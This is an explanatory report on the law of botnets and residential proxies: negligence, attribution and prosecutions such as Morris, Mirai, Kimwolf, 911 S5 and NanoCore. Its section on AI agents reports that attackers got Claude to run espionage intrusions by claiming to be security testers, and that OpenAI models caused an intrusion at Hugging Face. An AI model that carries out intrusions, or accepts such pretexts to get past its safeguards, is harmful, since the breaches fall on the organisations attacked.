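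Robertson thought the BBC was very unlikely to be prosecuted, because its programme had probably done no harm and may have led people to improve their security. But Daniel Cuthbert had been convicted of unauthorised access for using a simple command to test a tsunami appeal's website, which he suspected was fake after giving it £30. He had affected far fewer computers than the BBC. Prosecutors evidently have some freedom to overlook well-meant hacking, but they don't always use it. The owners of the 22,000 computers didn't need that leniency, because they didn't know their computers were infected. An AI company that deliberately tested a model on strangers' systems would have to rely on it.

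### Suing a careless owner

To win a negligence claim, the hospital must show that the family owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the law compensates. Chandler's *Liability for Botnet Attacks* examines these requirements for a claim against internet providers, mainly under Canadian law. Each requirement is harder to meet against a household than against a provider.

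**Duty.** Courts are reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's crime, but they sometimes do. Canadian courts have held landlords liable when poor security exposed tenants to attack, and someone who leaves the keys in a car may be liable if a thief foreseeably injures somebody with it. The people at risk in those cases are nearby, whereas an infected router could harm almost anyone with an internet connection, and a court may hesitate to find that a household owes a duty to all of them. Chandler argues for a wider duty on the internet because everyone on it is connected.

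**Breach.** The hospital would have to show that a reasonable household would have updated the router. Many people don't know that routers need updates, and even careful owners get infected. In 2005 the US government's computer emergency team recorded three major outbreaks of worms that antivirus programs could not yet recognise. A warning letter would help the hospital far more here than it would a prosecutor, because it would have given the family a specific reason to act.

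**Causation** is hard to prove because, if the family had unplugged its router, the customer would probably have rented another one from the same website. It is even harder to prove when thousands of machines flood a site together, since removing any one of them makes no difference.

**Damage.** The hospital has probably lost money and staff time without any injury to a person or damage to property. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and courts restrict negligence claims for it, partly because such losses can spread without limit. In one exception, *Union Oil v. Oppen*, an American court let fishermen recover lost profits from the oil companies responsible for a spill. Chandler thinks the internet is a similar shared resource, but one family is hard to compare to an oil company. A patient injured by the break-in would not face this particular obstacle.

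The hospital would also need to show who had been using the connection. Music and film companies ran into this problem when they sued people whose internet addresses had shared copyrighted files. In a case over the film *Elf-Man*, a court dismissed claims against account holders because neighbours or passers-by could have been using their Wi-Fi. Steel found that blaming somebody else worked far better in these suits than in criminal trials, even though civil cases have a lower standard of proof. Unlike the police, the companies could not seize and examine the defendants' computers.

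Victims would gain little by suing the owners, even if they won. Most households could not pay a hospital's losses, and suing thousands of them in several countries would cost more than it recovered.

### Who could prevent the harm more cheaply

Owners have little reason to spend money on security, because an infected router usually harms other people. Economists call a cost that falls on someone else an externality. One remedy is to place liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, even if someone else is more to blame.

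Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner made this argument about internet providers in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2006). Attackers are often beyond the law's reach, while providers are easy to find, control the connection and can influence subscribers through contracts and prices. Michael Rustad and Thomas Koenig, whom Chandler cites, wanted to reduce American providers' legal immunity because they believed the providers were no longer "delicate infants" in need of protection. Chandler had also proposed suing makers of insecure software, at least when a product was so widely used that its flaws endangered everyone.

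Internet providers can filter suspicious traffic and cut off infected customers, but they have weak incentives to do so. A provider that spends heavily on security protects its competitors' customers as well as its own and may lose subscribers to cheaper rivals. Liability would impose the same cost on every provider in a country.

Chandler takes the objections seriously. Providers might invade customers' privacy or block anything unusual as a precaution. They might also misuse their new powers. One Canadian provider had already blocked a website run by its employees' union during a labour dispute. Small providers would struggle to pay for monitoring, and higher prices might drive poorer customers offline. Botnets could also move to countries without such rules. Security tools do not guarantee success, since a list of the most infected networks in the first half of 2005 included several providers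 that gave customers free antivirus software and firewalls.

The case for provider liability was stronger when most botnets consisted of home computers. A provider can block an infected router or camera, but normally only the manufacturer can write the update that repairs it. One update could protect a million devices, so the manufacturer can prevent much of today's malware more cheaply than the provider can. Relying on the manufacturer doesn't help if it installed the malware on purpose, as Google alleges Videostrong did.

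The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, puts more responsibility on manufacturers. Since September 2026, it has required them to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. From December 2027, new connected products must have no known exploitable flaws when they go on sale, and manufacturers must supply security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. The heaviest fines are €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The update requirement does not cover the family's old router because the manufacturer sold it long before the rules took effect.

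The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation without proving negligence. A product can be defective because it lacks security updates, and the manufacturer owes the victim just as much if a hacker exploited the flaw. This largely removes the problem of third-party crime. The problem of economic loss remains, because only individuals can claim, and only for harm such as injury, damaged property or the loss of private data. A family that lost its photographs to malware might have a claim against a router's manufacturer, but a hospital that lost money would still have to rely on other law, such as negligence.

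## Why the person behind a botnet is hard to identify

The family is neither guilty nor worth suing, so the hospital has to look for the customer who guessed its passwords and the botnet operator who infected the router. It can't identify either of them from its own records, so investigators have to work back from the family's connection through machines and accounts that belong to other people. Establishing which machine, person and organisation are behind an intrusion is called attribution.

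### From the hospital's log to a name

| Step | Evidence needed | Who holds it | How long it lasts | How the trail breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Login records with exact times | The hospital | As long as its staff keep logs | There are no logs, or the intruder deleted them |
| Subscriber | Which customer had the address at that moment | The internet provider | Varies, often with no legal minimum | The provider has deleted the record, or several customers shared the address |
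| Device | The malware and the servers it contacts | The family | On some models, until the next restart | The malware disappears, or nobody examines the router |
| Controlling server | Access logs, commands, source code | A hosting company | Until the botnet operator moves, sometimes within days | The server has gone or is in an uncooperative country |
| Payment or account | Sign-up details, login addresses, transactions | The proxy seller, chat and email companies, cryptocurrency exchanges | Varies, though public blockchain entries are permanent | False names, laundered money, exchanges that check nobody's identity |
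| Named person | Seized devices, messages, witnesses | The suspect and associates | Until someone wipes or discards the device | Several people used the account, or police cannot reach the suspect |

Matching an address to a subscriber is hard because providers reassign addresses between customers. If the hospital's clock is wrong, the police may visit the wrong house. Some providers also put many customers behind a single public address, and their connections can then be told apart only if the hospital logged the port number. Many countries do not require providers to keep records of which customer had which address, according to a Europol assessment cited in TechTarget's *The prosecution gap*. American investigators can require a provider to preserve the records it still has for 90 days, and then for another 90, but this doesn't recover records it has already deleted.

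The router probably kept no record of the traffic it relayed. An investigator who watches it while the malware is running may learn which server it contacts. From there, the investigator can try to trace both the botnet operator, who logs in to run the network, and the customer who used the proxy. The proxy seller may have recorded the customer's account and payments, but it has little reason to keep good records because its customers pay for anonymity.

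The case against the alleged administrator of the Kimwolf botnet shows how investigators can identify a suspect. *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint* (Peterson, 2026), written by an investigator for the Defense Department's inspector general, sets out the evidence for a US court. In December 2025 an employee of the network company Lumen noticed known Kimwolf servers communicating with a machine that Lumen hosted. The machine was the botnet's control server, and Lumen hosted it only briefly. With a search warrant, Peterson obtained its source code, its attack logs and the addresses of everyone who had logged in with full control. Victims confirmed that attacks had hit them on the dates and at the times in the logs.

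That evidence connected the server to the attacks but not to a person, because some of the logins came through services that hide the user's own IP address. Two of the addresses from these services also appeared in the login records of two Discord accounts whose user had discussed the botnet. That user had sometimes logged in without such a service, from home connections in the Ottawa area. The IP addresses of those connections also appeared in the records of several Google accounts, including one in the name of Jacob Butler, and browser cookies showed that one device had used three of these accounts. At the request of the Canadian authorities, the internet provider confirmed that it had assigned many of the addresses to Butler's home, including one for just three days.

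Many people can use the same disguised address, so none of these links would be convincing alone, but together they were enough for the police to search the home in March 2026. The police reported finding videos Butler had recorded of himself launching attacks. Two people who said they knew him as the botnet's administrator also spoke to investigators, although Peterson warned that fear of prosecution might bias one of them. The Justice Department also cited transaction records, according to SecurityWeek. Butler had denied any involvement to the journalist Brian Krebs, who named him in February, three months before Butler was arrested on a US extradition warrant (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026).

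What Peterson calls "significant operational security lapses" made it possible to trace the botnet to a person. Someone who had never opened those Discord accounts from home would have been much harder to find. Examining the malware would not have helped much to identify them, because Kimwolf was built on the code of an older botnet, Mirai, and anyone has been able to copy that code since 2016.

### Why an address does not identify a culprit

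The central issue in the copyright suit over *Elf-Man* was how little an IP address proves. The best-known American ruling on that issue is *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), which concerned illegal copies of the film *The Cobbler*. The film's owner traced the copying to an IP address in Portland, Oregon, and sent 400 notices to it but got no reply. It then sued the unknown user and obtained the subscriber's name from Comcast, the internet provider, according to Project DisCo's *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales Provides Additional Clarity on Contributory Infringement* (2018). DWW notes that the subscriber, Thomas Gonzales, ran an adult care home where residents and visitors could use the connection.

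The federal appeals court for the western states upheld the dismissal of the case. Several people and devices can share an IP address, so paying for the connection was not enough to reasonably infer that Gonzales had copied the film. The film's copyright owner had to allege "something more", according to Justia's *Cobbler Nevada, LLC v. Gonzalez* (2018). Gonzales was also not liable under copyright law for failing to police the connection, even after 400 unanswered notices, because nobody alleged that he had encouraged the copying.

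The ruling concerns what a civil claim must contain, so police can still use an IP address as a lead. But the same reasoning applies more strongly at a criminal trial, where the standard of proof is higher. Malware also greatly increases the number of possible culprits. Whoever copied *The Cobbler* had probably been in or near the care home, while the person using the family's router could be on another continent.

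### How residential proxies put owners in the way

Proxy sellers profit from this confusion. The largest known case is 911 S5, which US authorities shut down in May 2024. According to the indictment, YunHe Wang and others infected millions of home computers from 2014 to 2022, partly through VPN programs such as MaskVPN and partly through pirated software. The computers were associated with more than 19 million IP addresses, including about 614,000 in the United States. Wang allegedly controlled them through about 150 servers, roughly half of them leased from American companies, and earned $99 million from selling access.

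Customers used the connections for fraud, stalking and bomb threats. The U.S. Justice Department's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation* estimates that 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims came from 911 S5 addresses, with confirmed losses of more than $5.9 billion. An agency that traced one of those claims by its IP address would have found a household that had installed a free program. The authorities announced one arrest, Wang's. They had come across the service while investigating people in Ghana and the United States who were using stolen cards at an online shop for military personnel. The actual losses from that scheme were only about $254,000.

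Counting addresses exaggerates the size of these networks, since one computer can have many addresses over the years. The Justice Department reported that SocksEscort listed only about 8,000 infected routers in February 2026, despite its 369,000 addresses. This turnover also makes tracing harder, because an investigator may reach a router months after the seller stopped using it.

Websites cannot easily block the traffic either, because doing so would shut out real customers. In a chat message that Peterson attributes to Butler, the writer said that 28 percent of the infected devices were in the United States and joked that sites "can't ban USA".

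The trade has grown since 911 S5. Aisuru, a botnet of at least 700,000 devices, is known for record-breaking traffic floods. In 2025 its operators began renting the devices to proxy services, which KrebsOnSecurity (2025) described as a quieter and more lucrative business. In January 2026 Google removed internet domains belonging to IPIDEA, one of the world's largest proxy networks, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). In July the FBI seized hundreds of domains associated with NetNut.

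NetNut belongs to Alarum Technologies, an Israeli company listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported. When a seller's owner is publicly known, investigators can skip most of the work of tracing the company and ask what it knew about the devices it was renting out. They still have to find the customers. Resale adds another company to trace, because sellers that lose their own devices buy capacity from competitors, according to Google. The company that took a customer's money may therefore never have controlled the compromised router that the customer used.

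State-backed hackers use home connections in much the same way as fraudsters. A group that wants to enter a ministry's email can choose a router in the same city, so that the login looks like it came from an official working from home, and then switch to another router before anyone investigates. Some groups build their own networks of hacked routers, and others rent space on criminal ones. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that more than 550 groups tracked by Google used IPIDEA connections during one week in January 2026, including groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. Because so many groups used IPIDEA, investigators who found one of its addresses in the hospital's log could not tell from the address whether to look for a spy or a thief.

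### How sure is sure enough

A security company, a government and a jury can each say who was behind an attack, but they need very different amounts of evidence.

Analysts at a security company judge who was behind an attack by comparing the malware, the servers, the targets and the attackers' working hours with earlier cases, then state how confident they are. They usually name a group, because their clients mainly want to know what to defend against. Anthropic, for example, said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind an espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025. *AI as Cyberattacker* (Schneier, 2025) quoted this, and commenters there discussed complaints that Anthropic had not published technical traces that other defenders could look for. The judgement may well be right, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

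A government that publicly accuses someone can also rely on intercepted messages and informants, and it doesn't have to reveal them. It can act on the accusation without a trial. In the 911 S5 case, the US Treasury sanctioned Wang and two other people, although the Justice Department announced only Wang's arrest.

To convict, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person committed the act with the required mental element. The defence can challenge every piece of evidence, so intelligence that an agency refuses to disclose may be useless at trial. Evidence that a group works for a foreign army does not establish who was at the keyboard. Prosecutors need less to begin a case. Peterson's affidavit had to show only probable cause, or reasonable grounds to believe that Butler had committed the offence, and an indictment is also only an allegation.

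A government can therefore be right about an attacker, and say so publicly, without having a case it could win.

### When the evidence or the suspect is abroad

If the control server is in another country, prosecutors normally send a request for mutual legal assistance through their own justice ministry to the foreign one. The foreign ministry passes it to a local prosecutor or court, which orders the hosting company to hand over its records. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention lets countries ask each other to preserve data for at least 60 days while the formal request is on its way. But these requests are often too slow to save evidence that disappears quickly, according to TechTarget. Ken Bagnall of the security company Silent Push told TechTarget that attackers deliberately place their servers in countries that do not work together.

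Investigations can be slow even when governments cooperate. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) opened its SocksEscort inquiry in June 2024, after the Americans reported that some of the servers were in France. The takedown came 21 months later, with help from authorities in eight countries. The takedown also covered Bitsidy, a payment service, which might help investigators trace payments to customers.

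Suspects are often harder to reach than servers. The United States has no extradition treaty with Russia or China, and a treaty would change little because both countries refuse to extradite their own citizens. The Justice Department said that three of the four men charged over Anyproxy and 5socks were Russian and the fourth was Kazakhstani. TechTarget lists more prominent suspects, including Dmitry Khoroshev and Maksim Yakubets. US prosecutors charged Khoroshev in 2024 as the alleged administrator of LockBit, a ransomware group that had taken more than $500 million from its victims, and he is believed to be in Russia. Yakubets, charged in 2019 as part of the Evil Corp group, remains at large despite a $5 million reward and is thought to be in Moscow.

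Prosecutors have reasons to bring charges they don't expect to try. An indictment stops the limitation period from running out, makes travel riskier for the suspect, and may scare off business partners. But publishing it also warns the suspect to stay at home. The indictment against Wang, a Chinese national, remained sealed until the day of his arrest in Singapore. Prosecutors who name suspects who are still free have often given up on arresting them by surprise.

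New treaties are unlikely to help soon. A United Nations cybercrime convention had 74 signatories by mid-2026 but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect. The Council of Europe's convention has more than 80 parties, but they do not include Russia or China.

### When a criminal directs an AI agent

A person who uses an AI agent to break into computers may leave evidence that an ordinary botnet operator would not. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can see the person's account, their instructions and often what the agent did.

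Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows how much such records can contain. Attackers used the company's model Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, such as scanning networks and testing stolen passwords. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, including the move from scouting to attack and the final choice of what to steal. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the break-in. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts and notified the authorities.

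Records like these could be even more useful for proving intent than for finding a suspect. A person who approves a break-in after reading a report on the target cannot easily claim that a Trojan did it. The attackers had also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and a prosecutor could cite that lie as evidence that they knew they had no permission. But an account, like an internet address, does not prove who was typing. Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, and it named no individuals.

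Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) identified two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One of them had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. Botnet investigators usually know less than this about a suspect, but an American prosecutor would still have to get the students out of China.

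Sometimes only the developer can tell whose AI model was responsible for an intrusion. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), OpenAI identified its own models as the source of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

Criminals can also hide from the AI company by using an innocent customer's account. A program that uses a model usually identifies itself with an API key, a secret code that the company also uses to bill the customer. One French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties and related organisations using only stolen keys, mixing the requests with those of the keys' real owners. Anthropic's records would at first have pointed to those owners, much as the hospital's log points to the family. Other criminals buy access from illicit resellers, which puts another party between them and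 the company.

If an attacker runs the model on their own hardware, no provider has records of its use. Any record of the instructions is on the attacker's machines, so the police can read it only after finding the attacker by other means. They can still investigate the victim's logs, the control servers and the payments, but these lead through the same proxies as before.

AI has also made an attack's sophistication a weaker clue to who is behind it. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* explains that investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a likely sign of a state and a crude one as the work of amateurs. Anthropic no longer considers sophistication a reliable guide, because it has seen lone criminals run campaigns that until recently would have required a skilled team.

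So far, no publicly reported hacking arrest from 2025 or 2026 appears to have depended mainly on an AI company's account records. Anthropic says it banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it can ban an account without knowing who the user is.

The first known US federal search warrant for OpenAI user data, reported in October 2025, concerned the administrator of child abuse websites. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) notes that earlier warrants may still be secret. OpenAI handed over a spreadsheet, but investigators identified the suspect from personal details he had revealed in chats on the sites, according to heise's *Precedent*. Damien Diggs, whose office prosecuted the 911 S5 case when he was a US attorney, expects "a lot more warrants" of this kind (Winston & Strawn, *Damien Diggs Discusses Use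 of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence*, 2025).

AI records have served as supporting evidence in at least one American computer crime case. PC Gamer reported that prosecutors allege Muneeb Akhter deleted a Department of Homeland Security database and about a minute later asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. The question is evidence of his intent. Identifying him was simpler because the databases were on the network of a company that had just dismissed his brother.

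In Japan, police have arrested several teenagers over attacks that involved programs written with ChatGPT. A 17-year-old from Osaka admitted taking about 7.25 million sets of membership data from an internet café chain, according to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025). *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* reports that police later arrested a second suspect, who denies some of the allegations. In June 2026, police arrested a 15-year-old for allegedly cancelling more than 46,000 subscriptions to an anime streaming service, according to The Record's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service*. He had changed his internet address about 30 times, but police found him through communication records and other evidence, according to Automaton.

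## When botnet operators and malware makers are convicted

Once the police have a suspect they can arrest, prosecutors still have to prove what that person knew and intended. In the cases that ended in conviction, this proof usually came from the defendants' own chat logs, advertisements or program designs. Nearly all of these defendants pleaded guilty, so judges have seldom had to decide how far hacking law reaches. Robert Tappan Morris did go to trial, and his appeal produced the best-known ruling on a program that did more harm than its author intended.

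### The worm that spread too fast

In the autumn of 1988, Morris was a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University. To demonstrate security flaws he had found in computers on the early internet, he wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. *United States v. Morris* (1991), a ruling by the Second Circuit federal appeals court, describes four ways the worm could enter a computer. It could exploit a bug in a mail program or in a program for looking up users, guess passwords, or use a feature that let trusted users move between computers without a password.

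Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without anyone noticing, so he designed it to use very little computing time. It checked whether each computer already had a copy, and normally copied itself only if the computer reported that it didn't. But Morris realised that other programmers could protect their machines by making them always report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response. He also expected the copies to disappear whenever someone shut a computer down, which typically happened every week or two.

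Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would check whether a computer already had a copy. An infected computer would pick up ten extra copies after 70 checks, and each copy would then check other computers. Morris released the worm on 2 November from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to hide its origin at Cornell, and soon saw that it was multiplying much faster than he had planned. Machines around the country crashed or froze. He and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but it got through too late because the network was clogged. Dealing with the worm cost each affected site an estimated $200 to more than $53,000.

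A jury convicted Morris under a CFAA provision that Congress had added in 1986. It applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and by doing so "alters, damages, or destroys information" in such a computer, or "prevents authorized use of any such computer or information". The conduct also had to cause losses totaling at least $1,000 within a one-year period. Federal interest computers included those that only the government used.

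Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access. He had meant to enter the computers, but not to stop anyone from using them. Some of the law's history supported him, since a House committee had described the offence as "malicious damage", which suggests an intent to harm. The government replied that the comma after "authorization" separated the damage from the word "intentionally". The judges did not find the comma decisive, so they compared the provision with the one it had replaced.

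The 1984 version used "knowingly" twice, once for the access and once for what followed. In 1986 Congress changed the first "knowingly" to "intentionally" and dropped the second. A Senate committee explained that the stricter word would protect people who accidentally opened someone else's files. Because that concern was about access rather than damage, the court held that prosecutors had to prove that Morris intended the access, but not that he intended the harm.

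Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his permission, because he was allowed to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court rejected this too, because he had not used the mail and lookup programs for anything like their normal purpose, and his worm guessed passwords on machines where he had no account. His permission to use some computers on a network did not extend to the others.

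The appeals court upheld his conviction. His sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine, plus the cost of his supervision.

Congress rewrote the provision in 1994 and 1996 and amended it again in 2008. It now protects almost any computer connected to the internet, and it grades the offence by the defendant's state of mind about the damage.

| Version | The act | Mental element for the damage | Usual maximum for a first offence |
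|---|---|---|---|
| 1986, used against Morris | Intentional access without authorisation | None | 5 years |
| Today, most serious | Knowingly sending a program, code or command | Intent | 10 years |
| Today, middle | Intentional access without authorisation | Recklessness | 5 years |
| Today, least serious | Intentional access without authorisation | None | 1 year |

A prosecutor could still convict someone like Morris without proving his state of mind about the damage, but only of the least serious offence. A felony conviction would require proof that he was at least reckless. The one-in-seven rule might prove that, because Morris knew extra copies could crash a computer and chose to allow some anyway.

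People who break in on purpose therefore can't escape liability by showing that they expected less damage. But the ruling does not make anyone liable for an accidental break-in. Morris designed his worm to enter other people's computers and deliberately released it, so the court did not have to consider a program that broke in against its maker's wishes, as an AI company's model might.

### Mirai and one of its descendants

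Three young Americans, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, both created and operated Mirai, the botnet whose code Kimwolf later reused. In 2016 they took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders and used them to flood websites with traffic. They looked for both known and undisclosed flaws, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*. That autumn Jha posted the source code on a criminal forum. A second botnet, of more than 100,000 devices, earned money by faking clicks on advertisements.

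Their knowledge was not hard to prove, because taking control of that many strangers' devices has to be deliberate. In December 2017, all three pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the CFAA. Jha also admitted attacking Rutgers University's network over almost two years, sometimes taking its student assignment portal offline for days.

None of them went to prison. In September 2018 a judge in Alaska sentenced each to five years of probation, 2,500 hours of community service and $127,000 in restitution. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance*, they had helped the FBI extensively with other investigations, and their sentences required them to continue. A New Jersey judge later gave Jha six months of home confinement for the Rutgers attacks and ordered him to pay $8.6 million.

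The case ended up in Alaska because the lead investigator, Elliott Peterson (who later wrote the Kimwolf affidavit), worked there and had found infected video recorders in the state, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Mirai Botnet Authors Avoid Jail Time* (2018). Those recorders, which belonged to a few unaware owners, gave prosecutors the local connection they needed.

The Mirai charges concerned the botnets that the three men ran, not those that strangers later built from Jha's code. Peterson traced one of these later botnets, Rapper Bot, to Ethan Foltz, a 22-year-old in Oregon. A hosting company's records showed that one of the control servers was paid for through PayPal, and PayPal's records led to Foltz's Gmail account. Google's records showed that he constantly searched security blogs for news of Rapper Bot. When agents searched his home in August 2025, he admitted building and running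 the botnet, according to the complaint that KrebsOnSecurity (2025) describes.

Foltz also handed over his chats with a partner known only as "Slaykings". The two discussed how to avoid the attention that was getting their competitors arrested. They kept the botnet to about 65,000 devices, which was big enough for powerful attacks but, they hoped, small enough to escape notice. They also limited most customers to 60-second attacks, and Foltz wiped the logs about once a week. These precautions made it harder to count the victims, but they are also good evidence that he knew he was breaking the law.

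On 21 August 2026, Foltz signed an agreement to plead guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, which carries up to ten years in prison. The agreement covers at least 370,000 attacks on 18,000 victims. He had not yet entered the plea before a judge when Lookout Eugene-Springfield reported the agreement.

### A tool with lawful uses

The case against Taylor Huddleston of Arkansas was harder, because nobody accused him of breaking into a computer. He wrote and sold NanoCore, a program for controlling a computer remotely. IT departments routinely use such programs, but NanoCore could also steal passwords and secretly switch on a webcam.

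Huddleston at first said that his products were legitimate tools for network administrators, and his lawyer argued that he should not answer for his customers' crimes, according to the International Business Times' *What is NanoCore?*. That defence would have been reasonable if he had sold only to administrators, but the Associated Press reported that he had marketed the program on hacker forums, knowing that buyers would use it illegally. Prosecutors argued that Huddleston knew from the start what his customers intended and acted to help them, according to Graham Cluley's *NanoCore’s author didn’t hack anyone, but he was imprisoned anyway*.

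His second product, Net Seal, probably weakened his defence further, because what he did with it is hard to present as a service to network administrators. Net Seal was licensing software, which sellers use to restrict a program to paying customers. Huddleston used it to help Zachary Shames distribute malware to 3,000 people, who infected 16,000 computers.

In July 2017 Huddleston pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions and admitted that he had intended his products for malicious use. A judge sentenced him in February 2018 to 33 months in prison and two years of supervised release. Two U.S. Department of Justice publications from 2018 differ on how many computers NanoCore's users infected or tried to infect. *Man Sentenced for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* puts the number at more than 100,000, while *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing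 Prolific Malware* puts it at tens of thousands. Pirated copies had been circulating since 2013, so some attackers never paid the $25 Huddleston charged.

He pleaded guilty, so no court decided how much a seller of such a tool must know about the buyers. Prosecutors would have had a much weaker case if he had advertised the same program only to companies that manage their own computers.

### Marcus Hutchins

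Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, became famous in May 2017 for finding the "kill switch" that stopped WannaCry. A few months later, US authorities arrested him in Las Vegas. Prosecutors said that between 2012 and 2015 he had helped create and sell Kronos, malware that customers used to steal bank details, and a related program called UPAS Kit.

He pleaded guilty to two counts in April 2019, each with a maximum of five years, and prosecutors dropped eight others. The two counts were for marketing and distributing the malware, according to Bloomberg's *Cyber-Crook Turned Global Hero Avoids Prison in Malware Case*. The plea did not settle whether making and selling malware is a crime in itself, which KrebsOnSecurity (2019) called a "sticky legal issue." KrebsOnSecurity recommended law professor Orin Kerr's analysis of the charges.

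At the sentencing in July 2019, the judge found that Hutchins had prevented far more damage by stopping WannaCry than Kronos had caused. He imposed a year of supervised release and no further time in custody. Marcy Wheeler, a journalist who followed the hearing, noted that prosecutors had shown little convincing evidence of specific losses and that almost all the victims were outside the United States (quoted in KrebsOnSecurity).

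Huddleston, whose program had lawful uses, went to prison, while Hutchins went free despite having helped make a program for robbing bank customers. A maker's knowledge may decide whether there is a conviction, but the sentence can depend heavily on the maker's later conduct.

### Selling access to infected machines

Under US law, infecting computers to build a botnet is a crime, and so is using the botnet to attack someone. It is less clear that merely selling access to computers somebody else infected is a crime. Because of this gap, US prosecutors could not charge a man who sold a botnet to undercover officers.

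The CFAA prohibits trafficking in passwords and similar information, but only with intent to defraud. The Justice Department considered this too narrow because control of an infected computer may not count as a password or similar information, and because buyers also use botnets for purposes other than fraud, such as flooding a website. The department wanted Congress to add the words "means of access" and replace the intent-to-defraud requirement. Prosecutors would instead have to prove that the seller knew the conduct was wrongful, and knew or should have known that someone would use the access to hack or damage a computer.

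Security researchers worried that such a law might apply to their own work. The department replied that they would be protected because prosecutors would have to prove knowledge of wrongdoing. That is some protection, but "should have known" is close to negligence, which is an unusually low standard for a serious crime.

Congress does not appear to have adopted the proposal. The provision still refers to passwords and similar information and still requires intent to defraud. Even so, prosecutors have convicted many sellers, mostly because the sellers had also broken into the computers or controlled the infected machines.

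Sergei Makinin's business closely resembled the one in the hospital case. He advertised more than 23,000 "highly anonymous" proxies on his websites and earned at least $550,000 from them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. But he controlled the infected devices himself, so prosecutors did not have to rely on the sales alone.

The same was true of Ilya Angelov, a Russian who received two years in prison and a $100,000 fine in March 2026. He had co-managed a group that infected up to 3,000 computers a day through spam, as The Record reported, and sold access to them one by one. His customers included ransomware gangs. One organisation linked to the group extorted more than $14 million from over 70 American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian cybercriminal sentenced to prison for using a “botnet” to steal millions*.

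Other defendants sold access to organizations' networks. Catalin Dragomir, a Romanian, was sentenced to 56 months in prison after breaking into a computer at an Oregon state government office and selling access to it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Aleksei Volkov was sentenced to 81 months in March 2026. The charges he admitted included trafficking in access information, but he and his partners had also hacked victims' networks, deployed ransomware and shared the ransoms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Initial Access Broker Handed 81-Month Sentence*.

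The case of Feras Albashiti shows most clearly how prosecutors can work around the gap. He too sold access to an undercover agent, in May 2023, but he had broken into the networks of at least 50 companies himself by exploiting firewall flaws, CyberScoop reported. Because he was also selling login details, the U.S. Department of Justice charged him in *United States of America v. Feras Khalil Ahmad Albashiti* under a separate law against trafficking in "unauthorized access devices", which also requires intent to defraud. He pleaded guilty.

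A reseller who never touched the infected machines and had no passwords to sell would still be hard to charge, unless prosecutors could prove the reseller agreed to help with the buyer's crimes.

### What a maker must know

Prosecutors also charge many malware makers on the basis of agreements of that kind. Dariy Pankov, who developed the password-cracking program NLBrute, pleaded guilty in 2023 to conspiring to commit computer and access device fraud, and agreed to forfeit $358,437 (IRS's *Russian malware developer pleads guilty to conspiracy* (2023)). In ransomware cases the charge is often conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which is a scheme to get money by deception over electronic communications. Evgenii Ptitsyn, whom South Korea extradited in 2024, pleaded guilty to that charge after developing the Phobos ransomware with others and offering it to other criminals, according to the U.S.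 Department of Justice.

Oleksii Lytvynenko, a Ukrainian, was sentenced to four years in prison for wire fraud conspiracy in September 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Wire Fraud Conspiracy* (2026) reports that he belonged to the conspiracy behind Conti, ransomware that infected the computers of more than 1,000 victims. Paganini (2026), in *Conti Hacker Who Built Malware and Attacked Victims Gets Four-Year Sentence*, describes him as both a developer and an attacker. Conspiracy charges are useful against such groups because prosecutors don't have to show which member broke into which computer.

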